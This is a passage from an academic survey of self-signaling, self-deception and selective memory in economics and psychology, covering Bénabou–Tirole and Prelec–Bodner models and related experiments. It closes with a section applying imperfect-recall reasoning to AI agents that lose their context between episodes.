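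where u is outcome utility, the value of what the act brings about. V(θ) is how good or bad the person would feel on learning for certain that the trait is θ. The person gives θ probability f(θ) before the act and f(θ | x) after it, and the sum runs over all possible values of θ. This sum is the diagnostic utility of the act, the pleasure or pain of what it reveals, and κ is its weight. (Prelec and Bodner write the weight as λ.)

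Diagnostic utility can be large when little else is at stake. Prelec and Bodner point out that taking a dollar from a collection plate reveals a thief as surely as taking the whole plate. *A Response to Prelec* discusses an ex-smoker considering a single cigarette, which has positive outcome utility but negative diagnostic utility.

Prelec and Bodner's main example is Tom, who is deciding whether to accept a casual sexual encounter. His temptation is the sum of a lasting appetite, which he would like to be low, and the chemistry of this occasion. Each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the encounter has other drawbacks worth 0.5 and κ is 1. Without diagnostic utility, Tom would accept whenever his temptation exceeded 0.5, which happens seven times in eight.

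If he cares what his acts reveal about him, his behavior depends on how he interprets those acts. He might take them at face value, ignoring any wish to impress himself. He would then estimate his appetite at 0.17 after abstaining and 0.55 after indulging. The difference of 0.38 gives him a reason to abstain, so he indulges only if his temptation exceeds 0.88.

Alternatively, he might take into account that he sometimes abstains to think well of himself. The threshold he uses must then match the one he assumes when he interprets his acts, which happens at 0.84. He estimates his appetite at 0.28 after abstaining and 0.62 after indulging, a difference of 0.34.

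Tom might also allow for such a motive when he doesn't have it. This gives four cases, and in all of them his true appetite averages 0.50:

| | Takes his acts at face value | Allows for a motive to impress himself |
|---|---|---|
| Has no such motive | Indulges 88% of the time; average estimate of appetite 0.50 | Indulges 88% of the time; average estimate 0.58 |
| Has such a motive | Indulges 61% of the time; average estimate 0.40 | Indulges 65% of the time; average estimate 0.50 |

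Tom is right about himself on average only if his interpretation matches his motives. Prelec and Bodner call the bottom-left case "normal self-deception" and think it may be close to the truth about most people. In the top-right case, which they call paranoid self-scrutiny, he looks for ulterior motives that aren't there.

The theory can explain broken resolutions without assuming present bias. If Tom has to decide in advance, when the opportunity will arise only with probability p, the outcome utility of deciding to indulge is multiplied by p, but the decision reveals just as much about him. In the example, if p were below 1/3, he would resolve to abstain however tempted he was. If the resolution isn't binding and the opportunity then arises, the outcome utility counts in full and he may change his mind.

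Prelec and Bodner assume that a person judges each act as if he had forgotten the earlier ones. If he remembered them all, a lifetime of evidence would outweigh any single act. They defend the assumption by pointing out that people often give too much weight to their latest performance, such as a bad lecture. The theory therefore explains why an act matters at the time better than it explains why the act still matters years later.

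Bénabou and Tirole's agent has an undivided mind, with only one set of preferences and information at any moment. An earlier self acts knowing its motive, and a later self has to infer it. This account seems more natural for cravings, which are hard to have without noticing. Prelec and Bodner's divided mind is easier to accept for a trait like generosity, which a person may never feel directly.

### Hiding bad news from a later self

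An earlier self can also try to influence a later one by controlling what the later self remembers. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) consider someone who may receive bad news about her ability and later decides whether to take on a project. She can change the probability λ that she will remember the news, for instance by dwelling on praise or avoiding people who would remind her of a failure.

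Let q be the probability that she receives no bad news. If her later self recalls none, the probability that there really was none is

r = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)]

Let θ_L be what the project is worth on average after bad news, before subtracting the cost of effort c. Let θ̂ be what the later self thinks it is worth if it recalls no bad news, and let F be the distribution of c. If suppressing a memory is free and there is no discounting apart from present bias, an earlier self with bad news gains from hiding it when

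∫ (θ_L − c) dF(c), from βθ_L to θ_L, exceeds ∫ (c − θ_L) dF(c), from θ_L to βθ̂

The first integral is the gain from worthwhile projects that a discouraged later self would have turned down. The second is the loss from projects that an overconfident later self should have turned down. (If βθ̂ is below θ_L, there is no such loss, and the gain includes only projects with costs up to βθ̂.)

For example, suppose a project pays 100 if it succeeds, which happens 40 percent of the time after bad news and 80 percent of the time otherwise. Bad news and no news are equally likely, the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and β is 0.75. A self that remembers bad news takes on the project only if it costs 30 or less, although the project is worthwhile at any cost below 40.

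If the later self trusts its memory completely, it will take on projects costing up to 60 when it recalls no bad news. Hiding bad news would gain 0.5 on average and lose 2, so the earlier self lets itself remember. But if the later self assumes that the earlier self always hides bad news, it learns nothing from recalling none and takes on projects costing only up to 45. Hiding still gains 0.5 but now loses only 0.125, so the earlier self hides the news. Honesty and systematic denial are both equilibria, and in a third the earlier self hides half of its bad news.

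The paper's main result is that, when forgetting takes no effort, people with a mild present bias remember everything, people with a strong one hide all bad news from their later selves, and those in between may do either. In the example, the middle range runs from β = 2/3 to β = 0.8.

Denial can persist even when it does harm. In the example, honesty is worth 18.75 before any news arrives and denial is worth 16.88, because someone who always hides her failures cannot fully trust her successes. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a child whose parents praise everything. They find that denial can leave her better off if projects are rarely demanding enough for this self-doubt to discourage her.

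An agent who drinks to forget bad news must also forget that this was why she drank. If she remembers drinking heavily after some event, she might infer that the event was bad news. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that she may remember drinking the wine but not how much she wanted it for its own sake. Their account of hidden news therefore also depends on forgotten motives.

### Identity as an asset

In *Identity, morals, and taboos* (2011), Bénabou and Tirole model people who care about who they are and infer their values from their past choices. Someone who has given years to a church or a career may want to believe that it matters to her. A simplified version with a single choice shows why this can lead her to give more:

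U(a) = A · v̂(a) − c(a)

Here A is what she has built up, v̂(a) is how much she will later think she values each unit of it after act a, and c(a) is the cost of the act. A sacrifice that raises v̂(a) benefits her in proportion to A, so the more she has built up, the more she is willing to sacrifice to protect her belief that she values it.

Suppose half the members of a church are devoted to it (v = 1) and half are not (v = 0), but they can't later recall which they were. A sacrifice costs a devoted member 1 and any other member 3. If A is 3, there is an equilibrium in which only devoted members make the sacrifice, and the average payoff over all members is 1. If A is 6, there is an equilibrium in which everyone makes it, because refusing would look like proof of not caring. Members then can't infer from their sacrifice whether they were devoted, and the average payoff is still 1, even though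 they have built up twice as much.

Bénabou and Tirole's model produces escalating commitment and what they call a treadmill effect when people start with a large endowment. It also produces taboos on mere thoughts, which protect the belief that some things are priceless. For example, a person who worked out how much money she would accept to end a friendship might later remember that she had considered selling it.

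The explanations differ in what they require:

| Explanation | What the person must know when judging herself | What she must not know | Does it need present bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment among selves | Whether an earlier self lapsed | Nothing | Yes |
| Self-reputation | What she did | How strong her will is | Yes |
| Diagnostic utility | What she has just done | The trait behind it | No |
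| Selective memory | How often she hides bad news | The bad news | Yes, unless she simply enjoys thinking well of herself |
| Identity as an asset | What she did | How much she values what she has | No |

### Forgetting the motive but not the act

Self-reputation is possible only if people forget their motives more easily than their acts. In their 2001 chapter, Bénabou and Tirole treat this as a difference of degree. Memories of feelings are the least reliable, outcomes and circumstances are harder to forget, and memories of significant acts may last longest, though they fade too.

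The theory can hold even if people often remember their motives accurately. Suppose that on Sunday the smoker remembers with probability m how strong her will was on Saturday. When she does, she learns nothing more about it from her conduct that day, so a lapse puts only 1 − m of the original reputational stake at risk. In the worked example of her weekend, a weak-willed smoker who always remembered her lapses had at most 1 at stake, and 0.25 was enough to restrain her. Fear of a lapse can therefore still restrain her if she forgets the strength of her will at least a quarter of the time.

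People can also learn from their own acts without forgetting anything. S. Nageeb Ali's *Learning Self-Control* (2011) models a decision-maker who is unsure how strongly temptation will affect her. She learns from experience and chooses how far to commit herself in advance. If she removes the temptation, she doesn't find out whether she could have resisted it. Ali shows that she may therefore never fully learn how much self-control she has, even though she reasons correctly, and gives the conditions under which she eventually will.

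Learning of this kind explains why a lapse might lead someone to ask a friend to lock up her cigarettes, but not, by itself, how she could resist a cigarette within reach. Explaining that requires a choosing self that cares what a less informed judge will conclude from its choice. Bénabou and Tirole create this judge through forgetting, but self-signaling does not require forgetting, since Prelec and Bodner create the judge by dividing the mind.

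### Signals that the sender can see through

If Tom abstains in order to think well of himself, and knows this is his reason, it is not obvious why abstaining should raise his opinion of himself. Someone who gives 25 cents to charity to feel generous can hardly treat the gift as proof of generosity. Prelec and Bodner nevertheless side with Ainslie, who wrote that "doing good for its diagnostic value may not invalidate that diagnostic value."

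Their reply relies on Bayes' rule. A Tom who allows for his own motive gives himself less credit for abstaining, but he would still think worse of himself if he indulged. He estimates his appetite at 0.28 after abstaining and 0.62 after indulging, and this difference is enough to influence him. His estimate averages 0.50 over all occasions, so he cannot improve his opinion of himself on average, but on each occasion he will think better of himself if he abstains.

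The benefit of abstaining may consist almost entirely of avoiding bad news. If Tom nearly always abstained, doing so again would leave his estimate close to 0.50, but a lapse would push it close to 1. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, where failing to wash confirms to the person that his hands are dirty, but washing does not assure him that they are clean.

This reply is weaker when nobody ever lapses. A lapse then has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not determine what it would mean, and the theorist has to assume a meaning. In the church example, the equilibrium in which everyone makes the sacrifice depends on assuming that a refusal would look like proof of not caring. Tom's case requires no such assumption, because his temptation is sometimes strong enough to make him indulge.

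People may see through themselves only in part. In their 2002 paper, Bénabou and Tirole replace the credibility of "no bad news" with

r_π = q / [q + π(1 − q)(1 − λ)]

where π is 1 for someone who fully allows for her own selective memory and 0 for someone who takes her memories at face value. They report that their results about multiple equilibria and welfare still hold as long as π is above a critical level. In the project example with β = 0.75, that level is 1/2. Below it, a later self that recalled no bad news would become so overconfident that the earlier self would rather be honest, and the denial equilibrium would disappear. The model therefore needs some self-awareness to explain how people get stuck in denial, but it doesn't need perfect self-awareness.

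The agents in Fudenberg and colleagues' *Selective-Memory Equilibrium* correspond to the case where π is 0. Suppose a smoker abstains on half of her evenings and remembers all of them, but remembers only half of the evenings when she smoked. She will have abstained on two-thirds of the evenings she remembers. If she is naive, more experience only makes her more certain that she abstains two-thirds of the time. If she knew how her memory worked, she would count each remembered lapse twice and correctly conclude that she abstains half the time.

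A naive smoker can be moved by her own signals because she doesn't notice that she is sending them. The objection applies only to people who do notice, and the Bayesian reply is meant for them. How much people notice may also depend on how easy their conduct is to measure. Sloman (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, told participants that going fast on a dot-tracking task indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence, and observed self-deception only when the feedback was vague.

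## Experiments on forgotten motives and self-signaling

Self-reputation can restrain a smoker only if she will later remember whether she gave in, forget how strong her will was at the time, and judge herself by what she remembers. She must also foresee this while craving a cigarette. Experimenters have mostly tested these conditions one at a time, more often with pain, money and snacks than with addiction.

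### Whether feelings fade faster than acts

The paper by Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin on memory for pain draws on a study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. In that study, 154 colonoscopy patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and afterwards judged it as a whole. Their overall judgments tracked the pain at its worst and in the last few minutes. The length of the procedure made almost no difference, although it ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour.

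For evidence on craving, Bénabou and Tirole rely on a 1999 review by George Loewenstein and David Schkade. It covers experiments and field studies in which people misjudged their past or future hunger, exhaustion, sexual arousal, or craving for drugs or alcohol. Only errors about the past matter for self-reputation.

The last few minutes of a colonoscopy strongly affect how painful patients remember it being. A wish to impress the doctor would not explain this, so the errors probably come from memory itself. But Redelmeier and Kahneman did not compare patients' memory for pain with their memory for anything they had done. Bénabou and Tirole argue plausibly that acts are easier to remember than feelings, but they do not measure the difference.

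A distorted memory can also be informative. A patient who remembers a procedure by its worst moment can still tell a terrible one from an easy one, and a smoker with the same kind of memory might know roughly how much she had wanted a cigarette. In the worked example of her weekend, fear of a lapse could restrain her only if, at least a quarter of the time, she forgot how strong her will was, but the pain study does not report how often such forgetting happens.

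### Memory that favors the self

There is better evidence that people forget unflattering things about themselves. In 2020, Ryan Carlson and colleagues reported five experiments in which a total of 3,190 people divided money between themselves and someone else, then tried to recall how much they had given. They tended to remember giving more than they had, even when accurate answers earned them money. The payment makes it less likely that they exaggerated only to look good to the experimenters.

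This error appeared mainly among people who had fallen short of their own standard of fairness, and it disappeared when they did not feel responsible for what they had done. Careless guessing could explain some of it, since a person who gave nothing can only err upward, but careless guessing should not depend on whether people feel responsible.

Charlotte Saucet and Marie Claire Villeval had found something similar in 2019, using games in which one player decides how much another receives. Players remembered their generous choices better than their selfish ones, and they made fewer errors when a computer had chosen for them. However, their errors about amounts were not systematically in their favor. Responsibility mattered in both studies, but their results differ on whether people fill gaps in their memory with something more flattering.

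The effect of bad feedback can fade in the same way. In Florian Zimmermann's study of IQ test results, negative feedback at first lowered people's opinion of their performance, but much of this effect had gone a month later. Positive feedback had a lasting effect. Learning from evidence alone would not explain this difference, because people should then retain both kinds of feedback.

Soo Hong Chew, Wei Huang and Xiaojian Zhao tested people's memory of an IQ test months after they took it. Some people remembered correctly answering questions that they had got wrong or that had not been on the test. People with a stronger present bias made both errors more often, but they were not more likely to simply forget a failure. This partly supports Bénabou and Tirole's account of why people hide bad news from their later selves, but a correlation cannot show that people falsify their memories to motivate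 themselves.

Not every finding of this kind has held up. In 2016, Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino reported that people remember unethical acts less well than other acts, even if they have only imagined committing them. Two years later, Matthew Stanley, Brenda Yang and Felipe De Brigard ran three studies, each with more than 200 people, and found no loss of accuracy in memories of imagined unethical acts.

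All of these studies concern acts and results, which, according to the theory, people should remember fairly well. They support the assumption that people forget lapses more easily than successes. But they also cast some doubt on the assumption that people remember their acts longer than their motives, since people misremember their selfish acts too.

### Taking credit for an inflated score

A later self also has to draw conclusions from its record, and it may overlook the reasons behind that record. *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception* describes a common way to test this. Some participants take a short knowledge test with the answers printed at the bottom, and others take it without the answers. Everyone then predicts their score on a longer test that has no answer key. Participants who had the answers tend to predict scores that are too high, as if the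 first test had measured what they knew.

The error does not last if people keep getting feedback. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, 36 people who had seen the answers to one test overestimated their scores on the next by 0.73 standard deviations. The gap fell to 0.35 on the following test and 0.20 on the one after, and this last gap was too small to distinguish from chance. People who had never seen answers showed no significant gap. Two of the researchers had coauthored a 2012 paper on honesty that its journal later retracted over problems with the data, so this result should not carry much weight on its own.

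*Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* links this kind of self-deception to a weakening of memories that come to mind without effort. But a person who has copied the answers also has a more ordinary reason to predict a high score, since predicting a low one would come close to telling the experimenter that she had cheated.

### Cold water and good news

Quattrone and Tversky (1984) report the best-known test of self-signaling in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*. Thirty-eight students held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told them that exercise changes tolerance for cold, and that the direction of the change reveals whether a person has an inborn heart condition that shortens life. Some students were told that tolerance rises after exercise in people with the condition, and others that it falls. After a minute on an exercise bicycle,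 they put their arms in the water again. Most students now held out longer if they had been told that increased tolerance indicated a healthy heart, and for less time if they had been told that it indicated a bad one.

The students could change what the test seemed to show by changing how long they kept their arms in the water, but this could not improve their hearts. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes them as cheating on their own diagnosis. A significant minority later admitted trying to influence the result, and these students were pessimistic about their hearts. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec regard them as having tried and failed to deceive themselves.

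The philosopher Alfred Mele offers an explanation that does not require one part of the mind to deceive another. In his view, a wish for good health could lead the students both to shift their tolerance and to believe that they were not doing so on purpose. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this attributes a lot to a wish, because whatever shifted the students' tolerance had to register how long they would naturally have held out and then produce a different result. It was therefore manufacturing evidence as well as interpreting it.

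Other explanations, which don't require the students to have wanted good news, are harder to exclude. The students may have wanted the experimenter to think they were healthy, or they may have done what they thought the experiment called for. Expectations could also have influenced the results, since a student who assumed that her heart was healthy would expect her tolerance to move in the healthy direction, and people sometimes feel what they expect to feel.

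In the second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide elections. Under one theory, a student who voted could imagine that like-minded people would vote too. Students who read this theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both. But saying one will vote takes no effort, and the theory may have made voting seem generally more worthwhile.

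The dot-tracking experiments by Sloman and his coauthors help address the worry that participants were trying to impress the experimenter. Participants shifted their speed in the direction associated with intelligence only when they got vague feedback. An experimenter can measure speed just as well when the feedback is precise, so participants who were performing for the experimenter should have shifted their speed in both cases. But precise feedback makes it harder for people to hide from themselves that they are speeding up. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* offers the speculation that uncertain feedback lets people half convince themselves that they performed well. Its participants still showed signs of deception in the electrical activity of their skin.

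### Guesses that change what people see

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also ran an experiment in which self-deception cost money. Eighty-five students at Princeton University who could not read Korean looked at 100 Korean characters and classified each as more "male-like" or more "female-like." They earned two cents each time they matched the majority opinion of an earlier group. The students then saw the same characters in a new order. Before each one appeared, they guessed whether it would be male or female, and after seeing it, they classified it again. Correct guesses and correct classifications each earned two cents, and the students learned nothing about their accuracy until the end.

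A student who guesses "male" and then sees a character that looks female must either admit the guess was wrong or decide that the character looks male after all. Calling it male cannot make the guess more accurate and will probably make the classification wrong.

Let θ be the probability that the student privately gives to the character's being male. Let a be what a correct guess is worth to her, c what a correct classification is worth, and κ the weight of diagnostic utility, as in Prelec and Bodner's theory. After guessing "male," she calls the character male if

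c(2θ − 1) + κa(θₘ − θ_f) > 0

Here θₘ is what she would infer about her own opinion from having answered "male," and θ_f is what she would infer from having answered "female." The first term favors an honest answer. The second is always positive, so it favors whichever answer confirms the guess. Suppose a and c are equal, κ is 0.5, every value of θ is equally likely, and she takes her own answers at face value. Then θₘ is 0.75, θ_f is 0.25, and she answers "male" whenever θ is above 0.375.

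To vary a and c, the experimenters offered a $40 bonus to the three most accurate students in each group. One group competed on the accuracy of its classifications, which raised c, and the other on the accuracy of its guesses, which raised a. The published percentages imply that students changed their original classifications at the following rates:

| | Guess agreed with the original classification | Guess contradicted it |
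|---|---|---|
| Bonus for accurate classifications | 22% | 40% |
| Bonus for accurate guesses | 16% | 49% |

Some changes are expected because the task is ambiguous, and the first column shows roughly how many. Students changed their minds much more often when doing so made a guess look right, and the difference was larger when the bonus depended on guesses.

They had little reason to do this to impress anyone, and plain learning would not lead them to revise a judgment because of a random guess. But self-deception is not the only possible explanation. A student who has just pressed the key for "male" may have maleness in mind and so notice the male-like features of the next character. This effect would be stronger if the bonus for guesses made her pay more attention to her guess. The bonus for classifications might have made her look more carefully at the character instead.

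The students' ratings of their own confidence are harder to explain this way. Confidence increased most among students who showed moderate self-deception. The theory allows for this, because a student who sees through herself gains little reassurance from confirming a guess. If κ is greater than 2c/a, she confirms every guess and learns nothing from it, but she continues because admitting an error would still be bad news.

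None of these experiments is about willpower. The closest to a willpower experiment that Mijović-Prelec and Prelec mention is an unpublished 2007 study by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch. Shoppers were willing to pay relatively more for a virtuous item, such as apples, when they could have chosen something like cookies instead than when everything on offer was virtuous. This fits self-signaling, because choosing apples is evidence of self-control only when there is a temptation to resist, although apples may also look healthier beside cookies.

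People might also want to believe good things about themselves because this makes them better at convincing others, as William von Hippel and Robert Trivers have argued. *Protesting too much*, a commentary on their theory, suggests instead that people deceive themselves to feel moral, and that deceiving others without guilt may follow as a side benefit. An experiment in which someone else sees the result cannot easily separate these two motives.

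### Choosing not to look

A person can also protect her opinion of herself by avoiding information. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang designed an experiment in which each participant chose between two options, one of which paid the participant a dollar more. That option might help or hurt another person, and the participant could click a button to find out which. Many did not click, and those who then took the extra dollar could tell themselves that they had not known it would hurt anyone.

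Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele modeled willful ignorance as self-signaling in 2017 and tested the model in two experiments. Many people made an ethical decision without looking at information about how it would affect others, then looked afterward. Laziness or a lack of curiosity is therefore a less likely explanation, because either would also have kept them from looking afterward.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. Forty percent of participants avoided the information, and people were 15.6 percentage points less likely to act altruistically when they could avoid it than when they received it automatically. Avoidance is therefore a robust finding, but its motive is less certain. Someone may avoid the information because she expects to feel guilty about the other person, rather than because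 of what she would learn about herself.

### One choice as a precedent

If people see a choice as a precedent, reminding them that they will face it again should make them more patient. Kirby and Guastello tested this on the people whose preferences had reversed in the researchers' auctions and who preferred a smaller sum immediately to a larger one six days later. According to Bénabou and Tirole, the experimenters then told these participants that they would get the same offer again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days and could choose differently each time. After hearing this, 33% chose the larger, later sum.

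In another condition, the experimenters also told participants that the present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time." The proportion rose to 46 percent, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. When, in a further condition, a single choice settled all five offers, 84 percent of the participants who had been impatient chose the larger sums.

In the condition that produced the 84 percent, one choice determined the rest, so the figure is not evidence of a precedent effect. Schuhr's *Regulation of Choice Behavior* gives a numerical example of how adding up rewards can by itself make people patient. Someone faces ten choices, forty days apart, each between $100 and $103 thirty days later. This person discounts delayed payments hyperbolically, so each extra day matters less when the payment is already far off. For the first choice alone, the $100 is worth 100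 and the $103 is worth 99.72, so the person would take the $100. Over all ten choices, the smaller payments are worth a total of 844.66 and the larger ones 846.24, so the same person would accept the whole series of larger payments.

This calculation does not involve self-image, and Schuhr notes that researchers have observed the same effect in pigeons and rats. In an experiment with real payments, which included a treatment that tied two choices together, Schuhr also found behavior consistent with adding up.

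When each choice is free, adding up the rewards is not enough to justify patience today. In the example, taking $100 today and being patient on the other nine occasions is worth 846.52, which is more than being patient every time. A person who understands this will be patient today only if she doubts that she could be impatient once and then stop. The 33 percent who switched in Kirby and Guastello's experiment are therefore the most relevant evidence of a precedent effect.

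Even so, their switching could have other explanations. The experimenters had looked for pairs of sums that produced a reversal, and some reversals may have been accidents that would have disappeared if the participants had answered again. Hearing about a series of identical offers may also have suggested to participants that consistency was sensible. This concern is greater in the condition where the experimenters said that today's choice predicted later ones. Schuhr objects that they presented this as fact without having established it.

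### When another chance weakens restraint

Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found the opposite effect. They offered people a choice between an immediately tempting option and a more worthwhile one, such as a lowbrow and a highbrow movie, or a large cookie and plain fat-free yogurt. Some participants thought this was their only choice, while others knew they would have a similar one the following week.

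| Choice | Participants compared | Chose the tempting option when they knew of one choice | Chose it when they expected another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 80 | 57.5% | 80% |
| Magazines | 60 | 53% | 83% |
| Snacks | 60 | 57% | 83% |
| Snacks, repeated with new participants | 80 | 47.5% | 70% |

In every comparison, people who expected another choice were more likely to give in, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.32. Each comparison involved no more than 80 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the two-day model of willpower, by contrast, expecting to choose again on Sunday can only strengthen a smoker's restraint on Saturday.

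Khan and Dhar think people gave in because they expected to behave better next time. In a separate experiment with 66 women, 67 percent of those who made a prediction said they would choose a highbrow magazine the following week, but only 36 percent of those who actually faced the choice picked one. In the first snack experiment, participants who expected another choice between the snacks thought they would feel less guilty about taking the cookie. Expecting a later choice between movies did not significantly reduce expected guilt or change what participants chose. In the second snack experiment, 90 percent took the cookie when they knew they would get yogurt the following week.

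A demand effect seems unlikely, because Khan and Dhar asked participants in these experiments to guess the purpose and nobody guessed correctly. The magazine experiment also provided evidence against the explanation that people wanted variety and took the more tempting item first. Those who had expected a second choice were no less likely to pick a lowbrow magazine in the second week.

It is less clear that the experiments measured self-control. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) found that most consumers do not see choosing a pleasurable food over a useful one as a failure of self-control. They do see a failure when a choice violates an important long-term goal and they expect to regret it. Choosing between a cookie and yogurt may not test the willpower of someone who isn't on a diet. Khan and Dhar's participants did associate the cookie with guilt, but feeling guilty about a snack is different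 from losing faith in one's ability to resist.

Perhaps people treat a choice as a precedent only when they believe it predicts later ones, which would reconcile the results. Khan and Dhar suggest that this belief comes naturally with addictions and other habits, but that people often think they can have steak one evening and a low-fat dinner the next. Kirby and Guastello's repeated offers of identical sums may have made consistency seem more likely than a choice of movies did. If so, precedents could still strongly affect smokers, but an experiment would have to test this on them.

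### Testing the whole chain

The evidence is strongest for self-serving memory. The experiments include large samples and payments for accuracy, and two show that responsibility affects memory errors. Studies of self-signaling use more varied designs, but most of their results can also be explained without self-image. Evidence that people forget motives faster than acts is indirect, and evidence for a precedent effect is mixed.

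When Bénabou and Tirole published their theory in 2004, they said that no study had directly tested whether personal rules work because of self-reputation. None of the experiments described here does so either. People do rely on such rules. In one survey that Bénabou and Tirole cite, 37 percent of respondents set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45 percent of those said their spending would rise a great deal without it. But a budget could also work by keeping people informed, or by making them feel guilty when they exceed it.

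To test the whole chain, an experimenter would have to vary what the later self can learn about the earlier self's motives. Suppose smokers who are trying to quit use a phone to record each craving and whether they smoked. The experimenter tells one group in advance that they will see both records the next morning, and the other that they will see only whether they smoked. The experimenter receives the same information from both groups, so a wish to impress the experimenter should affect them equally. A bargain among successive selves would also work equally well in both groups, since it requires only a record of lapses.

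Self-reputation predicts that smokers will resist more if they know their cravings will be hidden from them later, because their acts will then be the main evidence of their willpower. The prediction is clearest when cravings are equally hard to resist each day. If some days are harder than others, smokers might also use the record of a craving as an excuse for giving in, and the experimenter would need to measure each day's difficulty separately.

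## AI agents that keep no memory between episodes

Huck and Müller doubted that experimenters could make people absent-minded, but this is easy to do with AI agents. Conitzer (2019) notes in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that making human players forget something specific is generally impossible or wrong, whereas the designer of an AI system can choose exactly what it recalls. Tewolde and colleagues argued in 2024 that designers won't always choose perfect memory, because the way AI agents work often makes them forgetful. Such forgetting follows known rules, so it is easier to model than a person's. Designers sometimes withhold memory on purpose, for instance to protect privacy or to test an agent.

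The agents here are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) that work through a task in many steps. They can run commands, search files or send messages.

### What an agent has left when its context ends

A language model produces each response from what it learned in training and the text it is given, called the context. The context includes the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of any tools it has used. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to working memory and gives its maximum size for current Claude models as one million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The next conversation starts without this text unless another program supplies it.

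An agent can also forget during a conversation. Some chat programs drop the oldest text to make room for new text. Even before the context is full, a model recalls the text in it less accurately as the context grows. Anthropic calls this context rot.

AI companies offer several ways to carry information forward. Compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. Anthropic describes tool-result clearing, which removes old results that the agent could fetch again but keeps a record of the tool call. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that lets an agent write files and read them in later sessions. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes stored conversations that a developer can reopen in another session or on another device.

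| Method | What the agent can still read | What it may have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of earlier work | Details that the summary leaves out |
| Tool-result clearing | The record that it used a tool | What the tool returned |
| Memory files | Whatever it wrote down | Everything else |
| Stored conversation | Messages, tool calls and their results | Anything the system did not store, such as its reasoning |

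Once an agent's tool results are cleared, it is like Halpern and Pass's agent, which sees a chance move and then forgets it. It may know that it looked up a price but not what the price was. Looking it up again usually solves this, unless the price has changed.

Memory files help only if the agent writes to them before its context is reset. Because a reset could happen at any moment, the memory tool adds an instruction to "assume interruption" to the model's prompt. Some Claude models also receive a running count of the context space they have left.

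### One run that loses its context

Suppose an agent has to send a client exactly one invoice, and its context resets once during the job. Without notes, it can't tell whether the reset has happened yet. Like the absent-minded driver, it has to act differently on the two occasions, so it can succeed only by chance. If it sends the invoice with probability p each time, it sends exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2.

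A complete progress log removes the problem. Anthropic recommends that the first session of a long software project create such a log, and that each later session read it at the start and update it before ending. But sending an invoice and recording it are separate steps. If the agent sends the invoice first and the context resets before it makes the entry, the next session will find no entry and send a second invoice. If the agent makes the entry first and the context resets before it sends the invoice, the client will not receive one.

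The better order depends on which mistake is worse. For software, Anthropic advises marking a feature complete only after checking that it works from end to end. An agent that follows this advice may repeat some work after a reset, but it is less likely to skip something unfinished.

### Many copies at once

Many users can run copies of the same model at the same time. Tewolde and colleagues suggested in 2023 that it can be useful to treat these copies as a single agent, even though one copy does not have another's information. This treatment does not require any copy to forget anything. A decision tree can list the copies' choices one after another, so if their contexts are identical, their decision points lie on one path and in one information set.

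One example is a system that recommends content on many people's phones but cannot communicate with the phones during the day. The developer wants to learn what people like. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, all users see the same content and the developer learns very little. If each phone instead tosses a fair coin between two kinds of content, then with only ten phones, the chance that all of them show the same kind is 1 in 512. In this example, randomizing does almost as well as giving each phone its own instructions.

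It does much worse when exactly one copy should act. Suppose ten copies notice that a server has failed, and the repair works only if one of them restarts it. If each acts with probability p, the chance of success is

10p(1 − p)⁹

which is highest at p = 1/10, where it is about 39 percent. With more copies, the best possible chance falls toward 37 percent. A shared coin toss would not help, because all the copies would see the same result and do the same thing. If the copies had numbers, copy 1 could restart the server and the repair would always work.

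Copies can also share notes, but notes are less reliable for them than for a single agent working through a task in order. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store that several agents can use at once without overwriting each other's entries. Two agents could still read the store before either had written anything, and then both restart the server. To prevent this, the store would need a way for one agent to claim the job.

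### Repeated episodes

An agent may also face the same kind of task repeatedly, each time with no memory of the earlier ones. Tewolde and colleagues mention an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, an AI driving assistant that takes over when a human driver makes a major error. The assistant has to judge how good the driver is without keeping any record of them.

Suppose half of all drivers are careful and make one major error a year, and the other half are careless and make four. After taking over, the assistant can end the trip, for a loss of 2, or hand back control, for no loss if the driver is careful and an average loss of 3 if the driver is careless. Its choice does not affect how many errors the driver makes later.

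Four out of five takeovers involve careless drivers. An assistant with visit-weighted beliefs therefore expects handing back control to cost 4/5 · 3 = 2.4, so it ends the trip. With one driver of each kind, always ending the trip costs 10 a year, compared with 12 for always handing back control. An assistant with outcome-weighted beliefs thinks the driver is equally likely to be careful or careless. Under causal decision theory, it expects handing back control to cost only 1.5, so it hands back control, even though that policy costs more over the year. Under evidential decision theory, it also counts the other takeovers it would handle in the same way, so it ends the trip.

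The example supports Conitzer's suggestion that it may not matter which theory of self-locating belief an agent with imperfect recall uses, as long as the designer combines it with the right decision theory. He also considers leaving out these beliefs and comparing policies directly, but notes that in complex environments it can help enormously to separate forming beliefs from making decisions.

The assistant does not have a coordination problem, because the loss from each takeover adds to the total, but it still does worse without memory. If it could count a driver's errors, it would hand back control after the first and end the trip after any later one, since only careless drivers make more than one. That would reduce the yearly loss from 10 to 9.

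### The developer as the driver in the bar

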